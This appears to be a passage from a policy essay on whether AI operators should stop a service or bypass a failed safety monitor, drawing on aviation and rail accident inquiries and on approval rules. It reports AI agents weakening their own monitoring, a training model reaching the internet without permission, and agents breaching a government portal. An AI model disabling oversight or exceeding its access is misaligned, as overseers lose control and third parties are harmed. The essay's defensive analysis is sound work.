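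If the service receives 20,000 requests an hour, a four-hour stop turns away almost 80,000 harmless ones. It also prevents about 8 harmful successes, made up of the 7.6 that the bypass would add and the 0.4 that would have got past both filters in four normal hours. The bypass therefore does less harm only if one harmful success is less than about 10,000 times as bad as one refusal. An operator can often judge this ratio without putting a value on either harm. An insult from an office assistant is far less than 10,000 times as bad as a refused request, while instructions that help someone commit a poisoning are far more than 10,000 times as bad.

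Time appears in both formulas and cancels out, so "It will only be for ten minutes" is a weak argument for a bypass, because a stop would be just as short. Time does matter when one harm grows faster than the other. A user who gets an error for two minutes tries again and loses little, but one who gets errors all day may miss a deadline. This favours stopping at first, while staff find out what has failed, and considering a bypass only if the repair takes a long time.

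### Where the sum breaks down

Operators rarely know all these numbers. They can count the harmful requests that a monitor blocked, but not those it missed, and they may never have tested the second filter alone. An operator might know only that 5 to 20 harmful requests arrive each hour, that the miss rate will rise by 10 to 30 percentage points, and that the repair will take 2 to 12 hours. Between 1 and 72 extra harmful requests would then get through. This uncertainty doesn't matter if the operator would make the same decision at both ends of the range. Otherwise, the operator should keep the service stopped while someone narrows the range, for example by running the second filter on stored requests.

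Repair times are hard to predict. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling fault disrupted OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). In another outage, servers lost their network connections, and OpenAI attributes part of the delay in restoring them to a lack of "break-glass" tools, which give engineers emergency access when the normal route is down. An operator that approves a bypass because it expects a half-hour repair should decide beforehand what to do if the repair takes all day.

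The sum also depends on outsiders not noticing the outage. If they notice after two hours and start sending 100 harmful requests an hour instead of ten, the four-hour total rises from 7.6 to almost 44. It would be higher still if they learned what the second filter tends to miss.

The formula is least reliable when a few requests could do enormous, irreversible damage. Suppose one successful request in a million to a biology model leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Each request causes 0.01 deaths on average, so the 7.6 extra requests cause 0.076. But one in a million is a guess. The bypass would cause about 0.00008 deaths on average if the true figure is one in a billion, and 76 if it is one in a thousand. The operator can't determine the true figure from its records, because even 3,000 successful requests without an attack would show with 95% confidence only that the chance is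 below about one in 1,000. In such cases, following a rule the operator made before the outage is safer than relying on an estimate that can be wrong by a factor of a million.

### The four parts of exposure time

Exposure time is usually the easiest of the four quantities to reduce. It consists of the time until the failure sets off an alert, the time until a person acknowledges it, the time people take to decide what to do, and the time the stop takes.

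OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 shows how much these parts can differ in length, though it happened in a training run, not in a service for customers. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes a model that sent queries to a public chatbot during an information-search task, although it had no permission to use the internet.

The monitor worked in this incident, so the time is measured from the model's misbehaviour rather than from a monitor failure, but the same four parts apply. According to the timeline in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, detection took up to 15 of the roughly 168 minutes (9%) and acknowledgement took three (2%). The automatic stop then failed, and deciding what to do and stopping the model by hand took the other 89%.

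Control Room now limits the last part to 35 seconds. It would have ended the September run in under 19 minutes if staff had decided immediately, but would have saved only half an hour if they had debated for two hours first. If staff decide not to stop a system, it can run indefinitely, however fast the stop mechanism is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff at OpenAI decided an evaluation did not need to stop, and that OpenAI later acknowledged some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

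The September failure is weak evidence about public services, which OpenAI shuts down with separate tools. The harm from stopping also differs, because stopping a training run delays an experiment but doesn't cut off customers' access. OpenAI gave up the affected run, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company planned to start a new one with better alignment.

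An operator can stop the system before deliberating, so that it never runs unmonitored while the decision is being made. A long meeting then prolongs the outage for users but doesn't expose them to unmonitored output.

When a monitor fails silently, detecting the failure can take far longer than all the other steps in handling it. Bajaj found a median detection time of 30 days for faulty evaluation machinery. At 1.9 extra harmful requests an hour, a 30-day failure would let through 1,368, compared with 7.6 for the four-hour bypass. An operator with a limited budget would probably prevent more harm by sending its filter a test request every minute than by refining its rules for bypasses.

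### What an outage does to users

There is little evidence about how much harm an AI outage does. Most of the research concerns people who gave up AI voluntarily or lost it for a long time, not people who lost it without warning for an afternoon.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The groups did not differ significantly in working time or emotional state. This suggests that stopping a general chatbot for four hours would do most users little harm. But the study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed those who depend on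 it most. The working-time result also doesn't rule out that people got less done in the same hours.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users of language models in South Korea got less done when they went without them for four working days. They postponed tasks, gave up on some and accepted lower standards in their writing. A private English teacher adjusted her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took her much longer. One student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. If others also picked a convenient week, the study understates how much an unexpected outage would disrupt people's work.

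A national ban on ChatGPT provides evidence about people who hadn't volunteered. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that novice software developers in the affected country became 15.2% less productive and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while intermediate and advanced developers showed no significant change. An outage of a few hours is unlikely to have such lasting effects, but it would probably also affect novices more than experts.

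The American and Korean participants had to do without every AI assistant, whereas in an ordinary outage they could have switched to another company's. Stopping one service is therefore less harmful than cutting off all of them, although users may switch to one with weaker screening. None of these studies focused on the people an outage is most likely to hurt, those who rely on AI to communicate or to understand medical instructions. An operator that serves them could learn more from its own past outages by counting the tasks users abandoned and asking some users what they did instead.

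### What delayed screening can repair

Delayed screening doesn't reduce the number of harmful requests that get through, but it can reduce the harm that each one does.

In the example, eight harmful requests get past the second filter in four hours. The main filter misses 5% of harmful requests, so once it is running again it should find, on average, 7.6 of the eight among the 80,000 stored requests. The operator can suspend the accounts that sent them. It can also look for patterns across accounts, such as several people each asking for one part of a dangerous procedure, which a filter that checks requests one at a time might miss. If an agent has exposed somebody's password, the operator can tell that person to change it.

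Notifications are most useful when they are quick. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's agents breached the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, which delivers the country's health and social payments, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. Even a prompt notification can't restore a deleted database that has no backup. If 70% of the expected harm happens before delayed screening is complete, the screening can prevent at most the other 30%.

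False alarms limit how much the operator can automate. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, it will raise about 800 false alarms along with the 7.6 real ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. Suspending every flagged account would punish hundreds of people for the operator's outage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* gives a similar warning about a monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation. It says that a flag means the actions need review, not that the user broke a rule. It also advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, because the monitor can miss problems.

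The restored filter must also check new traffic. If it has spare capacity for 5,000 requests an hour, it needs 16 hours to check the 80,000 stored ones. It should start with those most likely to lead to further harm, such as actions that changed a live system or requests from accounts created during the outage. The operator also has to keep private conversations it might otherwise have deleted, so it should set a date for deleting them.

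### What a standby monitor costs

A standby monitor prevents much of the rise in the miss rate. The best published guide to how much compute it needs is OpenAI's estimate for internal research, roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, although OpenAI says this varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. The 20% includes automated investigators as well as the first check, so a simple text classifier should need much less compute.

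At OpenAI's rate, an operator that spends $1 million a month on inference would pay another $200,000 to run a standby monitor on all its traffic. A main monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 44 minutes a month, so the standby would cost more than $4,500 per minute of outage. That is hard to justify for outages alone, although the standby would also catch some of what the main monitor misses when working normally.

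Running the standby on a random 5% of traffic would cost about $10,000 a month and would regularly confirm that it works. The operator would still need enough spare computing capacity to extend the standby to all traffic within minutes. The cheapest option is to leave the standby off until an outage, but the operator may then discover that it no longer works with the current model.

### Four services

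If a coding assistant's action monitor normally stops three destructive commands a week, four-hour outages would let through an average of one such command in every 14 outages. Stopping the assistant would leave every developer without its help for an afternoon, and novices would probably suffer most. The operator can avoid most of both harms by blocking only the riskier actions, as Claude Code does.

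Past failure rates give no sound basis for estimating how often a new kind of failure will happen or how bad it will be. OpenAI was therefore right to pause internal access to its long-running model after failures that nobody had seen before.

**A companion app used by minors.** The app should stop, because a single unscreened conversation that encourages a child to self-harm could do far more damage than a four-hour stop. Stopping may still do more harm than it would with a general chatbot, because some users become attached to the character they talk to. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who held digital funerals when an app called Soulmate shut down. It calls Character.AI's ban on minors "much-needed", but reports that several users experienced the ban as "absolute hell". These were lasting losses, and a four-hour stop is presumably much easier to bear.

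The operator can make the stop less distressing by explaining it. The review *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a finding that people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction would end than when it ended suddenly, particularly if they were strongly attached. A crash leaves no time for a warning, but the operator can prepare a message that calls the fault temporary, says when the companion should be back and gives a human helpline number.

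A stricter substitute filter could change how the companion talks. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users called their companions "cold" and "hollow". *Disrupted Companionship* cites research that linked the change to mourning and worse mental health, even though the companions were still available. A short, clearly explained pause might therefore upset some users less than a companion that suddenly seems like a different person.

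For a clinical tool, the decision depends on whether a clinician reads the output before anyone acts on it. If the tool drafts notes for doctors and its output filter fails, the doctors can replace the filter for a few hours by reading the drafts more closely. For a doctor who produces four notes an hour, two extra minutes per note would take eight minutes of each hour. Doctors can manage that for an afternoon but not for a month, and they will start to skim when they get tired. If the reading takes too long, they can write the notes themselves.

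When a tool advises patients directly, nobody reviews the advice before the patient sees it. If the tool's safety monitor fails, the tool should stop giving individual advice and direct patients to a staffed phone line. If nobody can answer the phone, stopping could leave a patient without urgent help, so the operator needs to arrange the phone line before launching the tool.

When a **classifier that guards against weapons misuse** fails, the operator should stop serving the model to the public until the classifier, or a substitute that has passed the same tests, is running. The harm per request is too uncertain for the formula, and screening answers later can't take back a dangerous one. Anthropic's review of its eleven-month gap found almost nothing alarming, but Anthropic learned this only afterwards. The people with access were also contractors on known platforms, whereas the operator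 of a public service has to expect strangers looking for a gap.

Blocking only questions about biology would be less disruptive, but the operator needs a working classifier to recognise those questions. A more practical option is to switch everyone to an older, weaker model that the operator has already judged safe to run without the classifier. Most of the 80,000 requests would still get a useful answer, and the few people seeking help with a weapon would get little help from the weaker model.

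## Whether temporary bypasses stay temporary

An operator that moves its users to an older model while engineers repair a classifier expects to move them back. If a product launch then takes up the engineers' time, the older model may still be running six months later, and new staff may take it for the normal arrangement. The main worry about conditional bypasses is that they will persist like this. Few users will complain about a missing check, so there is less pressure to fix it than there would be if the service had stopped.

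The most detailed evidence comes from accident inquiries in aviation and rail. In two cases, at Guam and at Boeing, a safeguard stayed off or broken for more than a year. In two others, at Southall and Überlingen, people died even though the safeguard had been off for only about a day or less.

### A warning switched off at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA's radar software there included a minimum safe altitude warning, which should have alerted controllers that the aircraft was too low, but staff had switched it off across nearly all of the airspace.

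*Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a two-page exhibit from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, explains how this came about. The system had been producing many false alerts, so in March 1993 staff prepared a setting that confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, about 3.6% of the area within 55 miles. Although no document records the agreement, people at the Guam facility, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to use the setting temporarily, until they found a better way to reduce the false alerts.

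The setting took effect in February 1995. A July 1995 evaluation reported that the warning was inhibited and that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but nobody could later find the notice. In February 1996, staff prepared a new version of the software with the same setting. The temporary measure had been in place for two and a half years by the time of the crash.

The chronology lists no substitute for the warning. Controllers and crews presumably had to rely on the pilots' own instruments, and the airport's glideslope, which guides landing aircraft in their descent, was also out of service that night. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the flight crew and named the FAA's inhibition of the warning as a contributing factor. In findings reproduced by the FAA (2022), the NTSB also judged the agency's quality assurance for the warning system inadequate.

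The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash by adjusting its parameters, so a better solution had been available and took little time once it had priority. The adjusted system still gave an average of 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, controllers would have received about 16,000 during the two and a half years when the warning was off. The nuisance alerts were a real problem, but the staff solved it by giving up 96% of the coverage.

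Before the accident, the FAA could commission a new radar without testing the altitude warning. Afterwards, it added the warning to the ground and flight checks for new radars, repeated those checks periodically, and began to set up central oversight of changes to the warning's software. Central oversight matters most for a fault like the one at Guam, because the people who copy a setting into a new version may not know why it is there.

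### A repair deferred at Boeing

The 737 MAX has sensors on both sides of the nose that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, an "AOA Disagree" alert should appear on the pilots' displays. The alert was a standard feature, but the House Transportation Committee found that it did not work on most of the fleet.

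In July 2015, Boeing's supplier fixed a separate display problem in the 737 MAX software in a way that made the angle-of-attack disagree alert depend on an optional dial. This disabled the alert on most of the aircraft, since fewer than 20% had the dial. Boeing retested the display problem and accepted the fix without noticing the change to the alert. It discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began carrying passengers on the MAX.

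Boeing's engineers, pilots and crew specialists reviewed the fault and concluded that it did not make the aircraft unsafe. They put off the repair until 2020, when the company planned a software update for a new version of the MAX. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. According to Boeing, its senior leaders did not know either.

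In October 2017, a Boeing employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing. A colleague said this wasn't a safety issue and recommended a routine digest for airlines instead. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it. In August 2018, it gave Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working.

Two months later, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft was one of about 200 flying without a working alert at the time. The committee counts the missing alert as one of three lost chances to discover the bad sensor before the flight, because a working alert could have warned the crew of the previous flight and then the mechanics.

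Boeing argues that the alert gave only supplementary information and was never meant to prompt a specific action. Pilots were supposed to rely on their airspeed and altitude indications. Even after the crash, Boeing's safety review board and an FAA board each concluded that the missing alert was not a safety issue, so a stricter review in 2017 might also have approved the deferral. The manual is harder to defend, because pilots who had read it could reasonably take the lack of an alert as evidence that their sensors agreed, just as a reviewer may trust an AI system's output because a broken filter has not flagged it.

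After the crash, Boeing told the FAA about the fault and moved up its schedule for the repair. The FAA certified the new software about 15 weeks after Boeing sent its supplier revised requirements. Boeing had delivered one aircraft with the repair by the time regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, after a second crash. In a later letter, DeFazio and Larsen, who had led the congressional investigation, asked for a review of the FAA's failure to act against Boeing over the alert.

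Boeing tied the repair to a release that was convenient for other reasons, and AI companies could easily do the same. A plan to fix a monitor in the next model has no firm deadline, because the repair will be late whenever the model is.

### Short bypasses at Southall and Überlingen

A time limit would probably have ended the bypasses at Guam and Boeing before anyone died, but it would have done little at Southall in west London. On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea passed a red signal there and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The high-speed train's automatic warning system, which sounds a horn at a caution signal and brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond, had been switched off because of a fault.

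Drivers had reported the fault, and overnight maintenance had not fixed it. The railway's rules allowed the train to run with only the driver's attention to the signals as a substitute. The train also had automatic train protection, a more advanced system that could have stopped it, but this was not switched on. The public inquiry under John Uff examined why nobody had turned the train round so that the driver could use the cab at the other end, which had a working warning system.

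A court fined the operator, Great Western Trains, £1.5 million. The company afterwards required its high-speed trains to run with automatic train protection switched on. Regulations made in 1999 also required a new system across the network, the Train Protection and Warning System, which can brake a train approaching a red signal too fast.

In March 2015, the crew of the steam locomotive *Tangmere* isolated the old warning system to get round an automatic brake application. This also disabled the newer system, which the crew had not intended. The train then passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett. Nobody was hurt, and the bypass lasted only minutes.

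On the night of 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, according to the official German investigation, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Technicians were working on the controllers' computer system that night, and the visual part of its short-term conflict alert, which warns controllers that two aircraft are getting too close, was unavailable.

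Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had a single controller covering all of the Zurich airspace while a colleague took a break. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* notes that this was normal practice at night because there was little traffic. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, and the controller had to keep moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had put the main telephone lines out of use, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not call to warn him.

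Light traffic was assumed to make up for the missing conflict alert. A Skyguide spokesman told Arab News that the sector had only five aircraft, compared with the usual 20 to 40. Another official told the Mail & Guardian that a controller could take a break on a quiet night whether or not the alert was off. That rule treats one controller as equally safe with or without the alert. It also measures risk by the number of aircraft, although two are enough for a collision.

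The BFU's investigators concluded that the job needed at least two people. By the time they reported, Skyguide was using three, according to Flight International's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Swiss prosecutors later charged eight Skyguide employees, including managers and the leader of the maintenance project, with negligent manslaughter.

The Southall and Überlingen accidents suggest that even a short bypass can be dangerous. In both, people planned to restore the safeguard soon and relied on one person's attention until then. An AI operator takes a similar risk if it switches off an action monitor for a night's maintenance and leaves one engineer to watch the agents alongside other duties.

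### Forgetting and getting used to it

The usual explanation for why people come to accept a missing safeguard is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually starts to treat a departure from its own standards as acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the Space Shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights and came to accept it.

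She described a cycle in which engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each safe return made the next acceptance easier. On her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and recorded their reasoning. Her theory is uncomfortable for anyone designing a bypass procedure because it implies that a group can complete every form and still gradually accept more risk.

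A run of bypasses without harm is weak evidence that bypassing is safe, just as a short run of passed tests would be. The Space Shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger accident were consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster of up to about 12% per flight. If each bypass has a one in 50 chance of leading to serious harm, there is a 67% chance that 20 bypasses will cause none, and most operators with that record would feel vindicated.

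The accidents fit this theory to different degrees. Überlingen fits best, because single staffing at night had become normal and continued when the conflict alert was off. At Boeing, a group reviewed the fault once and accepted it, without a long series of reassuring flights beforehand. At Guam, the inhibited warning seems to have been forgotten, since there is no sign that anyone reviewed it after July 1995 and decided to keep it inhibited.

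Operators need to know whether people have forgotten a bypass or become comfortable with it, because the remedies differ. An expiry date helps with a forgotten bypass because it forces somebody to look at it. It helps much less when people are comfortable with the bypass, because they will extend it. In that case, the operator needs new evidence at each extension, such as the results of sending old harmful requests through the substitute safeguard. A lack of incidents so far should not count, since that is the evidence that misled the Shuttle engineers.

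### What override rates show

If normalisation is common, people who can dismiss warnings are likely to dismiss more of them over time. Hospitals have studied this more than most industries, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations and records their responses.

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override is a mistake only if the alert was right. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts for outpatients and found that doctors overrode about 53% of them. The researchers judged a sample of the overrides and considered 53% appropriate. On these figures, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts, which is a serious failure rate but less than half the override rate.

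A single override rate also can't show drift over time. Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for drift in how primary-care clinicians responded to alerts. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and repeated reminders about the same patient made it fall further. But clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert as the months passed. This counts against the simplest version of normalisation, in which mere exposure wears people down, and the number of useless alerts seems to matter more.

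That result is consistent with what happened in Guam, where the bypass followed false alerts. It also makes it harder to interpret the fact that Claude Code users accept nearly every permission prompt. Most of the actions are presumably harmless, so users may be right to accept them even if they read none of the prompts carefully.

Alert overrides are an imperfect comparison for bypasses, because a doctor who overrides an alert sees the next one a few minutes later, while an operator who switches off a monitor gets no further warnings that might prompt a second thought. Override studies are therefore better evidence of why people want a bypass than of how long it will last. An operator that wants fewer long bypasses should probably start by reducing false alarms, since staff will want a monitor back if they find it useful.

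### The bypasses that nobody investigated

The four accidents show that a temporary bypass can last or turn deadly, but they can't show how often this happens. Public inquiries study bypasses that ended in disaster and leave out those where the warning system was working again the next day and no one was hurt.

Accident reports probably also make long bypasses look more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 bypasses begin, of which 990 last one day and ten are forgotten for 1,000 days each. If an accident is equally likely on every day of every bypass, about 91% of the accidents will happen during the ten forgotten bypasses. An investigator who saw only the accidents would conclude that bypasses usually become permanent, although 99% of them ended on time.

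The example also supports the worry, because the forgotten bypasses carry ten times the risk of all the others combined. An operator that ends 99% of its bypasses on time may still get most of its exposure from the remaining 1%. It would gain more from searching its configuration for forgotten bypasses than from shortening a typical bypass from four hours to three.

A fairer estimate needs a survey that doesn't start from accidents, and the FAA carried one out after Guam. It recertified the altitude warning at all 193 sites that had one and found that nobody had adapted the settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, to a new radar. It also flew test aircraft at 23 sites and found a previously unknown inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina.

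One hidden gap in 23 flight tests is about 4%, though with so few tests the true share could be from about 0.1% to 22%. The FAA's chronology doesn't cover how the agency chose the 23 sites or whether the gap at Florence began as a temporary measure. Still, the survey suggests that Guam was neither typical nor unique. It also suggests that operators should test the live system as well as its settings, because the certification exercise covered every site but only a flight test found the gap at Florence.

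An AI operator could run such a survey with far less effort by sending its test requests along every route to the model and counting the routes where nothing blocks them. Repeating the survey monthly would show whether the number of gaps is growing, which would be better evidence of drift than any single accident.

### AI systems kept in service with a known fault

Little public information exists about AI bypasses. There appears to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 in which a company learned that a safety monitor had stopped working, decided to keep a public service running without it, and later published how long the bypass lasted. Several well-known incidents look similar but lack one of these features.

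Anthropic's eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms was long enough to compare with the Guam case, but the company did not know about it. OpenAI knew its monitoring had limits when it turned off staff paging for internal Codex use, but that was a choice about which alerts deserved an immediate response. In its more serious incidents in 2026, OpenAI paused the affected work and resumed it with new restrictions. Those pauses are evidence that a company can stop, though they mostly affected internal research, where no customers were waiting.

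In the nearest case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the same day as the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. The model might direct a user to a crisis line at first, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. OpenAI also wrote that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity.

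ChatGPT stayed in service while OpenAI worked on both faults. The company introduced parental controls in September, and in October it reported that, in its own tests, its latest model remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the weakness "over time" but gave no date, so outsiders can't tell how long it had known.

This differs from a bypass after a crash because the classifiers were running and still caught some harmful content. The weakness in long conversations came from the model's training, so engineers couldn't fix it by restoring last week's version. There was also a strong argument against closing a service with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom would never have such a conversation. But OpenAI could have addressed the fault directly without closing the service, either by ending conversations at a certain length or by moving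 users who showed signs of distress to a new conversation with a human helpline at the top. Earlier that month, the company had introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, but users could dismiss them.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare. The details of Boeing's deferral, including the unsent digest, became public only through a congressional investigation after two crashes that killed 346 people. A system card, the document an AI company publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, usually describes the model at release, so the company can run a faulty filter six months later without contradicting the card. Lawsuits may reveal more cases, but like accident inquiries, they will be biased toward bypasses that went wrong.

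In the ChatGPT case, nobody could have said in August 2025 when a language model's safeguards would work reliably in conversations of any length, or whether they ever would. Older industries rarely face this problem. An aircraft mechanic knows what a repaired recorder looks like and can usually say when the part will arrive. An operator that can't describe the repair or estimate when it will be ready has no sound basis for calling the bypass temporary. It should assess the weakened service as it would a new product, and ask whether it would launch that product today.

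## Who must approve a bypass, who must be told and who reviews it

The Boeing case shows why it matters who decides whether a weakened service is fit to run. The reviewers who judged the broken alert harmless worked for Boeing, and so did the employee who agreed to the delay on the FAA's behalf. An operator can avoid this weakness by deciding, before any monitor fails, who can stop the service and who can let it continue.

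The engineer on call should be able to stop the service, or the part that relied on the monitor, without asking anyone. Complaints will soon reveal a mistaken stop, while a mistaken bypass may never be noticed. Requiring a manager's approval would also leave the service running unscreened until the engineer reached one. In OpenAI's September incident, staff were unsure whether the run was supposed to stop. If a rule had allowed any of them to stop it, they would not have had to settle that question first.

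The engineer also needs to know that nobody will punish an unnecessary stop, since someone who fears a reprimand will wait until they are certain. Where a full stop could hurt people, as with a tool that advises patients, "stop" should mean switching to a reduced service the operator has prepared, such as a staffed phone line. Restarting the full service while the monitor is down is a bypass, so the engineer can't do that alone.

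### An approver who does not answer for uptime

A bypass needs approval from someone with authority over safety whose targets, bonus and line manager are not tied to keeping the service available. A safety officer who reports to the head of product does not qualify. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI's 30-minute rule, under which the process halts unless safety and research teams confirm that an alert is false. Researchers know their own run best, but they also want it to finish, so it would be safer to treat what they know as evidence and leave the decision to the safety team.

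An approver who is unaffected by an outage may refuse every bypass request. An operator can reduce this risk by having the product team state in writing whom the outage is hurting and how badly. The product team should also be able to appeal to someone more senior, with the service staying down until the appeal succeeds.

The person who approves a bypass should be more senior when the possible harm is greater or the bypass longer. The periods below are illustrative, and they assume that the operator has tested a substitute safeguard and has it running:

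| What the failed monitor mainly stops | First approval | Anything longer |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harm, such as insults | Safety officer on duty, up to 8 hours | Head of safety, up to 3 days |
| Accidents by agents | Safety officer on duty, up to 2 hours | Head of safety, up to 8 hours |
| Deliberate misuse | Head of safety, up to 15 minutes | Head of safety and chief executive, up to 1 hour |
| Catastrophic misuse | Head of safety and chief executive, only if the substitute has passed the same tests as the monitor | The same two, after telling the board's safety committee |

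The periods have to count from the start of the exposure. Otherwise, four safety officers on successive shifts could each approve two hours, creating an eight-hour bypass that the head of safety never saw. If two monitors fail together, the decision should also move up a level.

Seniority doesn't guarantee better judgement. A chief executive knows less about the filter than the safety officer does and feels more pressure from customers. A bypass should therefore need consent from both. The second approver also has to look at the evidence. If two approvers each wrongly accept one bad request in five, and they judge independently, one bad request in 25 gets through. If the second approver only reads the first one's note, the rate stays close to one in five.

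A startup with five employees may have nobody who fits this description. It could pay an outside specialist to be on call, or give the role to a founder who has no product targets. If it can do neither, it should stop the service when an important monitor fails. This rule is harsh for a small company, but keeping a tested substitute filter ready is an inexpensive way to soften it, because switching to a substitute that does the monitor's whole job leaves little to approve.

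### Approval before the outage and after it

The chemical, aviation and nuclear rules rely largely on approving bypasses in advance, away from the pressure of an outage, and there is a strong case for copying them. A pre-approved bypass can also be used while the safety officer is asleep.

The time it saves is easy to exaggerate, though. If a service receives 20,000 requests an hour and stays down for 20 minutes while the engineer reaches an approver, it turns away about 6,700 requests. Twelve such outages a year would turn away about 80,000, as many as a single four-hour outage. For an office assistant, that may be acceptable in return for having someone look at each case.

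Pre-approval also leaves part of the decision to the engineer, who must judge whether the conditions hold and is usually responsible for uptime. The entry might require a substitute filter that passed its last test, and an engineer with 300 complaints waiting may not check carefully. Software can do this better by refusing to start the bypass unless the substitute has just blocked a set of harmful test requests and the model version matches the one in the entry. The engineer could then start a 30-minute bypass, which leaves time to wake the safety officer, who either confirms it or lets it expire.

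Advance approval should cover only a named monitor and a known type of fault, because nobody can foresee every fault. Approval written for a crashed filter is a poor guide if an attack caused the crash, so the engineer should lose the right to use it at any sign of an attack.

Approving a bypass after the fact is harder to defend. The argument for it is that a stop can occasionally endanger someone before an approver answers. For example, an agent may halt halfway through moving a hospital's medication records, and it would be unreasonable to make nurses who need the missing half wait for a signature.

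Once the service has run for an hour after a bypass without visible harm, refusing to approve the bypass means telling a colleague that they did wrong, and most people would rather sign. Staff also learn which word gets a bypass accepted. If "emergency" covers a large customer's deadline, they will soon use it for most outages.

An operator can keep the exception narrow by reserving it for threats to life or of serious injury, which rules out lost revenue. A few named people could use it for up to 30 minutes. The software would then stop the service unless an approver who took no part in the decision had confirmed the bypass. If the approver refuses, the operator should treat the traffic from that half hour as unauthorised exposure and screen it first. Monitors against catastrophic misuse should have no such exception, because an attacker may need only half an hour. A hospital that can't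 work within these limits needs a fallback that doesn't involve the model.

### Why the AI system may not approve its own bypass

AI agents increasingly write configuration files, restart services and handle alerts, so an agent could easily be the first to find that a monitor has failed. It should be able to stop its own work and call a person, but not to decide that the work may continue unmonitored.

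An agent's judgement is not fit to replace its monitor or to decide when to switch it off, even if the agent is right nearly every time, because the monitor is there for the remaining cases. An agent also reads text from strangers, such as web pages and emails, which could be written to talk it into a bypass. Copies of the same model are likely to share a mistake, so one wrong conclusion about when a monitor is unnecessary could affect thousands of sessions on the same day. If a human approver makes a mistake, the operator can question that person and take away their authority, but there is no real equivalent for a model.

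In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had weakened its internal monitoring after interpreting ordinary instructions as permission (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

OpenAI responded by changing its Auto Review system to automatically detect and block attempts to disable the monitoring, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI plans a safety case for every category of agent workload. The company will automatically terminate workloads that have no safety case or don't meet its terms. Control Room now enforces this requirement for research jobs.

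Blocking an attempt is the more direct of these changes, but it works only if the software recognises the attempt. Terminating any job that lacks a valid safety case doesn't require recognising what the agent is doing, but somebody has to keep the safety case accurate. Otherwise, a job could hold a valid approval that describes a monitor which no longer works. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour and was testing whether its models tend to look for reasons to avoid monitoring. Until it knows, operators have good reason to give agents no way to approve a bypass.

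Approving a bypass should require a credential that no agent can use, and the approver should give approval outside any environment the agent can write to. Permission should be explicit, so an instruction to tidy up code or send fewer messages should never count. The rule has to cover weak agents too, because removing a monitor takes little skill. TechRadar reports that OpenAI previously did not require misalignment monitoring for models equivalent to GPT-6 Luna.

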